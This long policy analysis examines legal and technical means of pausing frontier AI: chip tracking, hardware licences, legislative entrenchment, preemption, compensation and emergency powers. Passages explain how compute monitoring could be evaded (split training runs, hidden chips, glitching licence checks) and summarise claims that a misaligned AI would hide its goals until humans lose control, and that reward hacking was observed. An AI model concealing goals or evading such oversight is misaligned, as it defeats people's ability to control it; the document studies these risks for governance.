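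The ban would affect models well below today's frontier. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one on that scale.

Research limits would probably face the strongest legal challenge in countries that protect free speech. Barnett and Scher suggest studying American precedents such as the Invention Secrecy Act and the rules on classified information. Sunset clauses would be riskier under a treaty than in a purely domestic law. If one member's inspection powers lapsed, the others could no longer check whether it was training in secret, and might resume training.

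Verification would begin with finding the chips. Governments would compare sales records, owners' declarations, electricity use and intelligence reports, and follow up with surprise inspections. At monitored sites, inspectors would check whether chips were running existing models or training new ones. They would need continuing physical access at first, because remote methods are not yet reliable. Officials would also interview researchers; Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the restricted work.

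Nuclear inspections give some hope that a pause could be enforced, since they exposed undeclared enrichment in Iran. But chips do not give off radiation that border guards can detect, and some may be inside military sites that no government wants foreigners to enter. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and inspectors could not prevent it from building nuclear weapons.

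### Old chips, split runs and cheaper training

Petrie's switches would work only in new chips. Scher and colleagues argue that existing chips would matter even if new production soon dwarfed them, because the danger depends on how many chips escape monitoring, not on their share of the total. They would therefore track down chips already sold, and would not rely on voluntary registration, since each side would suspect the other of hiding some. A firmware update would not be enough on its own, because owners of hidden chips could refuse to install it.

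The 16-chip limit gives only partial protection. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ calculations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training. Sixteen of them would need about two years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴ calculations, but only a week to reach 10²², the level at which monitoring is supposed to begin.

Developers can also split up a run. Ansari cites a calculation showing that the training of BLOOM, a 2022 language model, could in theory have been disguised as 58 runs of 10²² operations each, none of which would exceed the draft treaty's monitoring threshold. Companies have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. One such project, INTELLECT-1, exchanged updates between sites only once every 38 minutes, which makes the traffic hard to recognise.

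Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that this weakens limits on the connections between chips. As a remedy, they describe chips that attach a receipt to their results, so that an auditor can add up all the calculations behind a finished model wherever they took place. But secure receipts would need the supervisor processors, which nobody has built yet. In the meantime, cloud companies could share customer records to detect split runs, though these records would not reveal privately owned chips.

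Falling computing needs are harder to counter. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. To keep giving the same protection, the limit of 16 chips would have to drop to about five after one year and fewer than two after two years. A single breakthrough can also match years of gradual progress. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing required by a factor of about seven.

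This is why the draft treaty restricts research as well as chips. Its supporters say they dislike restricting research, but think officials would otherwise have to monitor home computers, which they consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. If the research limits failed, a pause based on chips would work for some time but could not last for decades.

A pause must also begin before anyone has trained the dangerous model. After that, officials would have to control the model's use, and running it takes far less computing than training it. *Beyond Training* (2026) examines 20 ways to govern the use of finished models and finds that 12 have a close counterpart among hardware controls. The other eight would need separate arrangements.

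### Broken locks and abused keys

How secure a chip licence must be depends on who wants to break it. Ansari thinks existing techniques could, in principle, stop companies that only want to avoid costs or reporting. A well-funded criminal group might disrupt the chip's voltage at the moment it checks a licence, and Ansari doubts that Petrie's tiny blocks leave enough room for defences against such attacks. A government laboratory could physically alter a few chips but not thousands, so it would do better to plant a hidden flaw at the factory.

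His answer is to make tampering detectable by inspectors, as in nuclear inspections, rather than to build a chip that nobody can break. This would suit a treaty whose members accept inspections, but would do little against a country that stayed outside it.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) points out that the longer chips stay in service, the more time attackers have to find weaknesses. It suggests varying the designs so that one weakness does not compromise them all. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues for putting the monitoring on separate hardware. Improving security on the AI chip itself can delay the whole product, which gives manufacturers a reason to resist.

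The authoriser's keys are another weakness. Someone who stole them could issue unlimited licences, and someone who destroyed every copy could disable the chips permanently. Petrie recommends keeping secure backups and requiring several parties to sign.

The number of signatures required affects reliability as well as security. Suppose five governments hold keys and each independently signs on time 99% of the time. If all five must sign, about 5% of renewals will fail, and any one government can stop everyone's chips. If any three are enough, only about one renewal in 100,000 will fail, but a thief will need only three keys instead of five.

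Whoever controls renewal could also use it to win a trade dispute, protect established companies from competitors or punish critics. Petrie's design does not specify who the authoriser should be. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist giving the United States, or any small group of producers, the power to disable those chips.

Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more likely to lead to tyranny, because superintelligence could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. They would limit abuse through shared control, narrow powers and transparency. Their argument is persuasive only to people who think superintelligence is near, and it does not help a country whose hospitals lose computing power in a dispute over tariffs. The licensing law could reduce that risk by making renewal automatic unless a majority of the key-holders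 published a finding of danger. Officials would then have to act to start a pause, but chips hidden from the authoriser would still stop working.

### What the law already requires

Existing rules use computing thresholds to impose reporting and risk-management duties, not to stop training. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer must assess and reduce that risk. Regulators rely on the developer's own figures. A 2023 US executive order required reports on large training runs and computing clusters, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

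None of the instruments in force that Perez surveys applies to chips. Ansari advises governments not to pass laws that assume secure off-switches exist, because nobody could enforce them. He recommends that governments fund prototypes now and begin with chip registries, customer checks and common security standards, which a later pause would need anyway.

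## Which legal commitments can close off a later pause?

A legislature that decides against creating a power to halt AI systems this year can usually create one next year. Lawyers in Britain and the United States have long held that one legislature cannot bind its successors, so a later statute could override one that banned halting AI systems forever. But governments can still make a pause much harder. They can stop other authorities from acting, exempt existing systems from new rules, give companies a claim to compensation, or let hospitals and ministries come to depend on a model they cannot replace.

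### Can one legislature bind the next?

The US Supreme Court applied the principle in *Newton v. Commissioners* (1879). Ohio had "permanently established" a county seat at Canfield, and the Court held that a later legislature could move the seat. *Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (Levinson and Sachs, 2015) quotes the Court's reasoning that each legislature must be free to respond to the circumstances of its own time.

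Posner and Vermeule (2002), in *Legislative Entrenchment*, argue that courts and legislators should discard the principle that one legislature cannot bind a later one. They imagine a statute that bans bicycles from a park and requires a two-thirds majority to repeal the ban. A later simple majority could repeal the two-thirds requirement first and then the ban, unless the requirement also applied to its own repeal. Posner and Vermeule find nothing in the Constitution that forbids such a clause. They also point out that everyone accepts sunset clauses, which similarly restrict later legislatures by preventing them from keeping a law by doing nothing.

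Their main practical argument is that entrenchment makes promises believable. A government that needed a two-thirds vote to repudiate its debts might borrow more cheaply. In AI policy, legislators could use entrenchment to assure investors that nobody would halt the systems they had funded, or to protect a power to halt systems from lobbyists who wanted it repealed.

Roberts and Chemerinsky (2003), in *Entrenchment of Ordinary Legislation*, reply that the Constitution lets each house of Congress set its own rules, and that every new Congress must have this full authority. They also fear that entrenchment would prolong the influence of temporary radical majorities. Doran (2018), in *Legislative Entrenchment and Federal Fiscal Policy*, considers their constitutional argument circular, because the rules clause doesn't say whether an earlier Congress must yield to a later one or the reverse.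 He finds Posner and Vermeule's constitutional arguments no more convincing.

Doran thinks the dispute matters little in practice. Congress decides whether it has validly passed a law, so a later Congress could ignore an entrenching clause and legislate anyway. He sees a good case for binding promises about government debt, but prefers flexibility where conditions change quickly, as in national security. AI is more like national security than government debt in this respect.

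The FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause raises a milder version of the problem. Under the clause, another law could authorise the restrictions it covers only if that law expressly referred to the Act. Levinson and Sachs cite a 2005 opinion in which Justice Antonin Scalia argued that such a requirement does not bind later Congresses. On that view, the clause would restrain officials, but Congress could override it with any later law that plainly conflicted with it.

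### Laws that create their own defenders

A law can be hard to reverse even when a simple majority is free to repeal it. Levinson and Sachs give the example of Social Security, the American public pension system. No special voting rule protects it, but President Franklin Roosevelt designed it so that its beneficiaries would defend it. By contrast, a 2011 law capped much of the US government's spending for a decade, but Doran notes that Congress loosened the caps in 2013, 2015 and 2018.

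A halting power is probably more like the spending caps. A halt would hurt developers and their customers immediately, and they could organise against the power, while people whom it saved from an accident might never know. Long approvals or subsidies for AI services would work more like Social Security, because each year would add companies and users with a reason to defend them. Winter and Bullock warn that regulatory systems are harder to change than people expect. They use this to argue against detailed rules now, but it applies equally to laws that promise developers freedom from regulation.

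### Preemption without a federal rule

Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, can remove options from all fifty state legislatures at once. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

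Supporters of preemption want companies to have a single set of rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that preemption would improve federal finances by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, but this estimate rests on the association's own assumptions. Matt Schruers, who runs the CCIA, makes the more concrete complaint that some states require online services to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information that would let them do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

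Uniform national law also has advantages when officials want to halt a system. If one state ordered a developer to suspend a model and the developer could not separate users by state, it might have to withdraw the model everywhere, much as Anthropic did in June 2026. A national regulator would at least be answerable to everyone affected.

The 2025 moratorium would have removed the states' options for ten years without giving any federal body the power to act instead. California passed SB 53 that September, and New York passed the RAISE Act later in the year. The moratorium would probably have made both unenforceable. Neither law lets anyone halt a model, but officials deciding whether to halt one would need the incident reports that both require. Congress could have ended the moratorium early, but only if both houses and the president agreed.

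A shorter ban would do less damage, but three years is still a long time for AI. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes a June draft that would have displaced state laws on AI development for three years. At a panel on 1 December, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected to a three-year ban because states could not respond to new risks while it lasted. In three years, the length of tasks that AI systems can complete would grow 512 times on the faster of the two trends considered earlier, and about 35 times on the slower one.

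At the start of December 2026, no federal statute broadly preempted state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the weaker measures the administration had relied on. Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025, created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also denied some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws the administration considered onerous. In July 2026 the FTC sought comments on a proposed statement that federal law already overrides conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state laws.

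Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, but the state replaced it in May 2026 with a law based mainly on notices, before any judge ruled. A state may therefore give up a rule that looks expensive to defend, even if a court would have upheld it.

The FRONTIER Act, the federal bill closest to a national standard, would leave states some authority over AI. Its savings clauses preserve general laws, rules for companies and people who use AI, protections for minors, and states' control over their own purchasing. A state could therefore still stop its agencies from using a model it distrusted. Representative Trahan's proposed revision would also let states keep laws more protective than the federal one, but someone would have to decide whether, for example, a law that requires faster incident reports but weaker audits counts as more protective. PYMNTS's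 *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that the National Governors Association proposed a different division on 22 November, with the federal government overseeing national and international risks and states governing how people use AI in areas they already regulate.

Drafters could reduce the risk that neither federal nor state government can halt an AI system by having preemption of state law begin only when the federal rule takes effect and end if the federal power lapses. Otherwise, a federal halting power with a sunset clause could expire while the ban on state action continued.

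### Time for existing systems

New laws usually give companies time to adapt systems that are already running. This transition period can also protect a dangerous system from the new rules, and so can a permanent exemption, such as the one the EU AI Act gives some older high-risk systems.

Article 35 of Vietnam's AI law gives existing AI systems extra time to comply but lets the authority responsible for AI intervene in the meantime. Most systems in operation when the law took effect on 1 March 2026 have 12 months to comply. Those in health, education and finance have 18 months, until 1 September 2027, according to Baker McKenzie (2026). Systems may keep running during these periods unless the authority finds that one poses a serious risk of causing damage. The authority can then ask the operator to suspend or terminate that system, according to the law firm Viet An Law.

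The extra six months go to services that are especially hard to interrupt, but in which a faulty system could also do serious harm. The power to suspend makes the longer period easier to defend. Because of that power, operators also know from the start that their permission to continue is conditional, which weakens any later complaint that they relied on having the full 18 months.

Article 12, the law's general provision on halts, requires a serious incident. Unless another provision applies when the transition ends, officials will have less power over a hospital's diagnostic system in October 2027 than they had in August. A permanent power to suspend systems on evidence of serious risk would prevent this, and would also cover systems launched after the law took effect.

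### When reversing a promise costs money

Governments can also make a later halt expensive by encouraging companies to invest. Germany did this with nuclear power. A 2002 law gave each reactor a fixed amount of electricity it could still produce, and in late 2010 parliament extended the reactors' working lives by an average of 12 years. Within months of the Fukushima accident in March 2011, parliament reversed the extension and set a closing date for every reactor.

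Germany's Federal Constitutional Court upheld the accelerated exit from nuclear power in 2016. It ruled that parliament could take back the extra operating years without paying for them. But the government had to compensate companies that could not use all their electricity allowances from 2002, and those that had invested during the few months when they could rely on the extension. A first compensation law failed in court in 2020. In 2021, the government agreed to pay four companies about €2.4 billion. Swedish state-owned Vattenfall received more than half and dropped a separate claim under an international energy treaty.

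An American developer would probably find compensation harder to get. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. If a rule restricts property without seizing it, courts usually consider the economic loss, what the owner could reasonably expect when investing, and the nature of the government's action. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. A temporary pause in AI training would probably face the same case-by-case test. A developer that invested while Congress was already debating shutdown bills could hardly argue that the pause was unexpected.

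A company has a stronger claim to compensation when the government breaks a specific promise to it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court recognised trade secrets as property and held that a pesticide company might be owed compensation for the use or disclosure of data it had submitted while a statute guaranteed confidentiality. The company had no such claim for data it submitted when the guarantee did not apply. An AI developer could make a similar argument if officials promised to keep its model weights secret and then disclosed them.

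Contracts can also bind the government. During the 1980s, American regulators promised favourable accounting treatment to savings institutions that took over failing ones. Congress ended that treatment in 1989, and in *United States v. Winstar* (1996) the Supreme Court held the government liable for breaking its contracts. Levinson and Sachs describe the tension between such rulings and the rule that one legislature cannot bind another. A later Congress can still change policy, but the government may have to pay damages. A contract guaranteeing a developer five years of uninterrupted operation could therefore deter a halt without forbidding it.

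Investment treaties give foreign companies another way to challenge a pause. If South Korea ordered an American developer to shut down an AI service run from a Korean data centre, the developer might bring a claim under the two countries' trade agreement. Its claim would be weaker if it only sold access from servers abroad, because it might have no investment in Korea for the agreement to protect. In *Methanex v. United States* (2005), an arbitration tribunal rejected a Canadian company's claim over California's ban on a petrol additive. The tribunal indicated that a non-discriminatory rule made for a public purpose would not normally require compensation unless the government had specifically promised the investor not to regulate. Other tribunals need not follow that reasoning, so the risk is hard to estimate.

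Governments can limit these claims by reserving, from the start, the power to change course. The Social Security Act reserves Congress's right to "alter, amend, or repeal" its provisions. In *Bowen v. Public Agencies Opposed to Social Security Entrapment* (1986), the Supreme Court relied on that clause in holding that Congress could, without paying compensation, stop states from withdrawing their employees, even though earlier agreements had allowed withdrawal. An AI licence could similarly state that approval is revocable, name the grounds for suspension and say that the developer has no right to a minimum period of operation. Subsidies and government purchasing contracts would need similar terms, since a developer could otherwise base its claim on them.

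The drawback is that investors will demand a higher return from a project that officials can stop. A legislature could offer limited compensation for halts that prove groundless, covering direct costs but not lost profits. That would give officials a reason to check their evidence, though the prospect of a large payout could also make them hesitate when the danger is real. Compensation for halting a single model might be modest, because developers soon retire commercial models anyway. A long pause in training could lead to larger claims from data centre owners, although they could still rent out their computers for other work.

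### Dependence on a system nobody can replace

Even if a government owes nobody compensation, halting an AI system may do too much harm. In the earlier option-value example, deployment with an otherwise perfect rollback was worth 10 − 0.2k, where k is the harm from interrupting a bad system that people rely on. Suppose k starts at 10 and rises by 5 a year as hospitals, agencies and firms dismiss staff and abandon older software. After four years k reaches 30, and the value of deployment has fallen from 8 to 4. A tested substitute that kept k at 10 would keep that value at 8, so it would be worth spending up to 4 to keep the substitute ready.

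A hospital deciding alone would probably spend too little on continuity plans, because it would consider its own losses during an outage but not how its dependence makes officials more reluctant to protect everyone else. That is a reason to require such plans by law. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, already requires banks and insurers to have tested exit plans for outside technology services that support their critical or important functions.

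A useful plan for an AI system would set out which tasks can stop, which ones staff can do by hand and for how long, and how to move the records to another service. Staff would also need to rehearse it regularly. A hospital might work without its model for one day every few months, which would maintain the staff's skills and reveal tasks that nobody had listed. Perez proposes non-AI fallbacks for cases where a stop fails. They would also help when a stop succeeds, because a replacement model might have the same fault or fall under the same order.

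Backup plans that look adequate separately can fail when they are all used at once. If 400 hospitals name the same rival service as their substitute and it has spare capacity for 100, the other 300 have no substitute in a general halt. A regulator would have to compare the plans and require some hospitals to choose another service or keep a manual process. The same check should cover government departments, including the one that issues halt orders, because that department has its own reason to leave a model running if it depends on it.

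## Should governments prepare powers first or restrict frontier AI now?

People who disagree about the dangers of AI can often agree on modest precautions, such as making licences revocable and keeping a substitute ready, but they disagree about what else governments should do before the danger is clear. Winter and Bullock want governments to build up their abilities now and regulate heavily only if that proves necessary. Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank that favours free markets, sees value in leaving AI bills unpassed. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) think governments that wait may lose the ability to restrict AI at all.

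### Prepare, wait or restrict

Winter and Bullock call their strategy "radical optionality". It assumes that AI could transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, perhaps within ten years, and that nobody knows what such AI will be able to do. It also assumes that a technology with such military importance will eventually need some government oversight, and that governments need years to build the ability to provide it. Bullock (2026), restating the case in July, writes that even a small chance of AI this transformative justifies preparing.

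Most of the measures Winter and Bullock propose would give officials information or expertise. Developers would report sensitive test results to the government in confidence and publish the rest. Employees could warn officials about a serious danger even if their company had broken no law. Governments would hire more experts, test more models and help companies protect their weights. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden, and later abandoned, would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

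They also want regulators, not statutes, to decide which models count as frontier models. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months after the legislature passed it, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. A regulator could have updated the threshold without a new law.

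Winter and Bullock would set almost no limit on spending for such preparation. They argue that a 5% chance of helping society through such a large change would justify a measure even if the money was otherwise wasted. At those odds, a measure is worthwhile if success would bring a benefit more than 20 times its cost. But the same reasoning applies to harm. If a measure had a 5% chance of preventing a catastrophe and a 5% chance of enabling an equally bad abuse of power, it would have no expected benefit, however little it cost. Their case is therefore stronger for reporting and testing than for powers of compulsion.

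Rinehart applies the idea of a real option to regulators, who can act now or hold their authority in reserve until they know more. He stresses that AI companies already face consumer protection law, product recalls, lawsuits and more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other governance documents. In his view, legislators who rush to close the gap between technology and law are likely to regulate the wrong things.

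The comparison with finance is imperfect because the holder of a share option can use it at once, while a legislature that holds a bill in reserve still has to pass it, and an agency then has to hire people to enforce it. Rinehart also writes that detection matters more than prevention for existential risks. Detection requires testers and access to companies' information, so on this point he is closer to Winter and Bullock than his opposition to AI bills suggests.

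The best-known case for restriction is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) breaks the book's argument into steps: developers can reach superintelligence with current techniques; a system with the wrong goals would conceal them until people had lost control, so there would be no usable warning; and people could not learn from the first lethal failure, because it would cause extinction. The paper adds that Yudkowsky and Soares argue much less fully for two other claims their policy depends on: that a treaty is the best remedy, and that governments must adopt it now.

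Some of the people most worried about superintelligence ask for less than an immediate halt. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) wants governments to track AI chips, develop ways to monitor them, follow what models can do and begin talks between the United States and China. He describes this as infrastructure for a later decision and expects it to cost relatively little. His plan overlaps heavily with radical optionality, but he would also limit small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and require new chips to prove their location in order to work, which a company that wanted to own its chips would regard as regulation.

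### How much warning there will be

Suppose a government needs three years to build a competent regulator, and unmistakable signs of danger appear one year before a disaster. If the government waits for those signs before it starts, the regulator will be ready two years after the disaster. Rinehart's approach needs enough warning to pass a law and put it into effect. Winter and Bullock's approach needs only enough warning to use abilities the government already has, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect no usable warning.

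Governments may also miss a warning that others notice. Winter and Bullock point to the International Energy Agency, which predicted for more than a decade that solar power's growth would level off or decline, while the industry grew about 25% a year.

In 2026, warnings usually reached developers first. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview from general release that spring because it could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Britain's AI Security Institute then found that the model could, with some reliability, carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a person 20 hours. According to *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026), developers increasingly understand what their models can do weeks or months before the organisations that have to defend against them. Winter and Bullock note that releasing a model like Mythos Preview to everyone without warning would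 probably have been legal.

Voluntary pauses by developers can be warnings too, if officials hear of them. Anthropic's month-long freeze on its training environments in April 2026 became public only on 31 August. The June order against Anthropic began with a warning from another company, Amazon.

These episodes support reporting duties more clearly than they support a halt. Someone noticed the reward hacking in February and the Hugging Face break-in in July, which suggests current systems give some warning. But the argument for restriction concerns later systems capable enough to hide their faults. Supporters of restriction would expect weaker systems to fail visibly first, so visible failures in 2026 do little to settle the disagreement.

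### Which mistake is harder to undo

Winter and Bullock worry about rules that outlive their justification. They think excessive regulation of nuclear power caused hundreds of thousands of deaths by prolonging air pollution. They also cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, a law passed to deal with home taping that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. Still, they accept that nobody would want an unregulated market in nuclear weapons. They oppose both early restrictions and broad preemption of state AI laws because Congress would find either hard to reverse.

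Barnett worries more about what happens without rules. He lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, and rates how easily they could reverse each one.

| Rating | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | More efficient training methods; new approaches to AI; training a catastrophically dangerous model; releasing one; releasing models that can survive without human help |
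| Difficult | Spread of AI chips; spread of chip factories; training split across many sites; failed limits on research; society's dependence on AI; a more divided world |
| Reversible | Tampering with chip monitoring; lobbying by AI companies; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

The ratings are his own judgements. He uses "catastrophically dangerous" broadly, to include a model that could substantially help people build a more dangerous one, or that someone could modify to do so. Developers might already have trained such a model without recognising it. Deleting it would not reassure other countries, because the weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte and nobody can prove that every copy is gone.

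He cites estimates that training becomes up to 60 times more efficient each year, compared with the threefold gain considered earlier. At that rate, the draft treaty's limit on unmonitored chips would have to fall from 16 to below one within a year.

Both kinds of mistake can be permanent for the people they harm, including patients who die waiting for a treatment that AI might have found. Winter and Bullock add that AI might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war, so they do not accept that a small risk of extinction automatically outweighs every benefit. The difference in Barnett's list is still real, because a legislature can repeal a law but nobody can recall a published model.

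Restraint by one country may also achieve little if others keep developing frontier AI. Winter and Bullock doubt that restrictions in democracies would reduce the long-term risk, because authoritarian states would probably carry on. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) quotes the AEI's warning that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China", but uses game theory to argue that, under certain conditions, a moratorium is in a state's own interest.

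The risk of catastrophe can change a country's incentive to build superintelligence first. Suppose a country values building it first at 100 and a catastrophe at −1,000. If the chance of catastrophe is p, the expected value of building is 100 × (1 − p) − 1,000 × p, which is negative once p exceeds about 9%. Above that level, the country should prefer that nobody builds superintelligence, even if it is certain to win the race. But if a rival goes ahead, the country faces the danger anyway. A moratorium would therefore work best if both governments thought the risk was high and each could check on the other, which is why its supporters put so much effort into designing ways to monitor chips.

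### The Department of War and Anthropic

Even governments that agree about the danger may not be safe to trust with emergency powers. Winter and Bullock did not recommend wider emergency powers, partly because of a dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense).

Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Department of War. It refused to let anyone use its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The department demanded permission for "all lawful use". According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth formally found on 3 March 2026 that Claude posed a significant supply chain risk. The department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in their work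 for the department.

Winter and Bullock wrote in April that the government appeared to be abusing powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish a company for a lawful position in a contract negotiation. They also saw a problem with simply removing such powers, because in a real emergency people might want the government to be able to exclude a developer from defence supply chains or force it to modify a model. Officials had taken or threatened both measures in this dispute. They therefore left expanding emergency laws such as the Defense Production Act off their list. They preferred measures like model testing, which they think protect the public without giving officials an equal new way to threaten it. They also suggest that the law could allow officials to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders.

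Courts have since reached different results under two statutes. In August, a federal judge in California set aside the designation made under a defence procurement law that requires a risk from an "adversary". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the judge also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly.

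On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product, and the majority held that Anthropic did this by training restrictions into Claude. The majority accepted that the company might have noble intentions but said the law depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The dissenting judge thought the Act required malicious intent. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because the case involved national security.

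Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

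The appeals court's ruling covers only what the department and its contractors may use, so Anthropic can still serve everyone else. But it suggests how officials could use a loosely worded power to halt AI systems. Under the majority's reading, a safeguard that a developer builds into its model can be grounds for excluding the developer. If a law let officials order retraining whenever a model posed a "risk", they might use that power to remove safeguards as well as add them. Drafters could prevent this by defining the danger narrowly and forbidding orders that weaken protections against unlawful use.

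### A defined power or an improvised one

Officials can improvise an emergency power even if lawmakers refuse to create one. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) identified the Defense Production Act, the export regulations and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act as promising sources of authority. In May 2026, Ball and Frazier concluded that the president probably had no power to make developers submit their models for vetting, and proposed a voluntary testing period of two or three weeks before release. About five weeks later, the Commerce Department used the export regulations against Anthropic. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* argues that export controls are better suited to restricting defined uses, such as developing a weapon, than to withdrawing a whole service.

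In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion from Winter and Bullock about emergency powers. He thinks the June process was already open to capture, which critics warn AI companies could do to a new agency. Amazon's chief executive took his researchers' findings to the Treasury secretary, and officials acted within about a day without publishing an independent check.

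Rasser proposes that Congress create an independent review agency with a narrow emergency power. In an acute case, the agency would check the claimed danger within 72 hours and could then impose a temporary order. The order would lapse unless the agency published a written decision within 30 days. Remedies would range from a software patch to suspension, and courts could review them. Rasser would also restrict releases even when there is no emergency, by requiring a 30-day review before each one.

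The agency would need far more resources than the government now has for this work. Rasser wants to build it around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has about 30 staff and has received about $30 million in total since 2024. He reports an estimate that a properly equipped centre would cost $84 million a year. He thinks a 72-hour review is feasible only if the agency has already tested the model and can compare the new claim with its earlier results.

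A few days before the June order hit Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay quoted by Rozenshtein that "the government should have the power to block or deter deployment" of models that outside assessors find unacceptably risky. Amodei also asked for protection against political favouritism. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, considers the risk of retaliation particularly high for AI because people use it to create expressive content.

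Rasser relies partly on fixed, staggered terms to keep the agency's leaders independent. A reader commenting on Bullock's July essay noted that a Supreme Court ruling of 29 June lets the president dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. If the same rule applied to Rasser's agency, its independence would depend more on deadlines, published findings and judges. Defining a power would also do little to stop the government improvising unless Congress restricted the alternatives, as the FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause would. Rasser's narrow power still seems safer than the improvised order in June, but this does not address Winter and Bullock's objection to expanding broad powers.

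### What would prove each position wrong

Winter and Bullock say that most of the preparation they recommend would be redundant if AI progress levelled off and transformative systems were clearly not coming. They add that preparation would no longer be enough if such systems were imminent and serious dangers were already appearing. They do not say how officials would recognise either situation. Their case would also weaken if governments could build the necessary expertise in weeks, or if officials repeatedly turned information-gathering powers against critics.

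Rinehart gives no test for when waiting has failed. An obvious test would be whether officials detected a serious harm but could not stop it under existing law. The June order is ambiguous evidence for his claim that existing law is flexible. Officials found a legal tool very quickly, but the order's legality remains disputed.

The case for restriction is the hardest to test, because its supporters expect no clear signal before it is too late. Barnett says there are no visible points of no return, and Scher and colleagues favour conservative limits because nobody can reliably predict when dangerous capabilities will emerge. Several more years without a catastrophe would not show that they were wrong. Evidence against them would include accurate forecasts, made before training, of what a model could do, a reliable way to detect hidden goals, and proof that a developer had deleted every copy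 of a model. Barnett and Scher would end a halt once researchers had "justified confidence" that development could resume without catastrophic risk, which they think might take decades. They do not specify what evidence would suffice, so a treaty based on their proposal would need its own conditions for resuming development.
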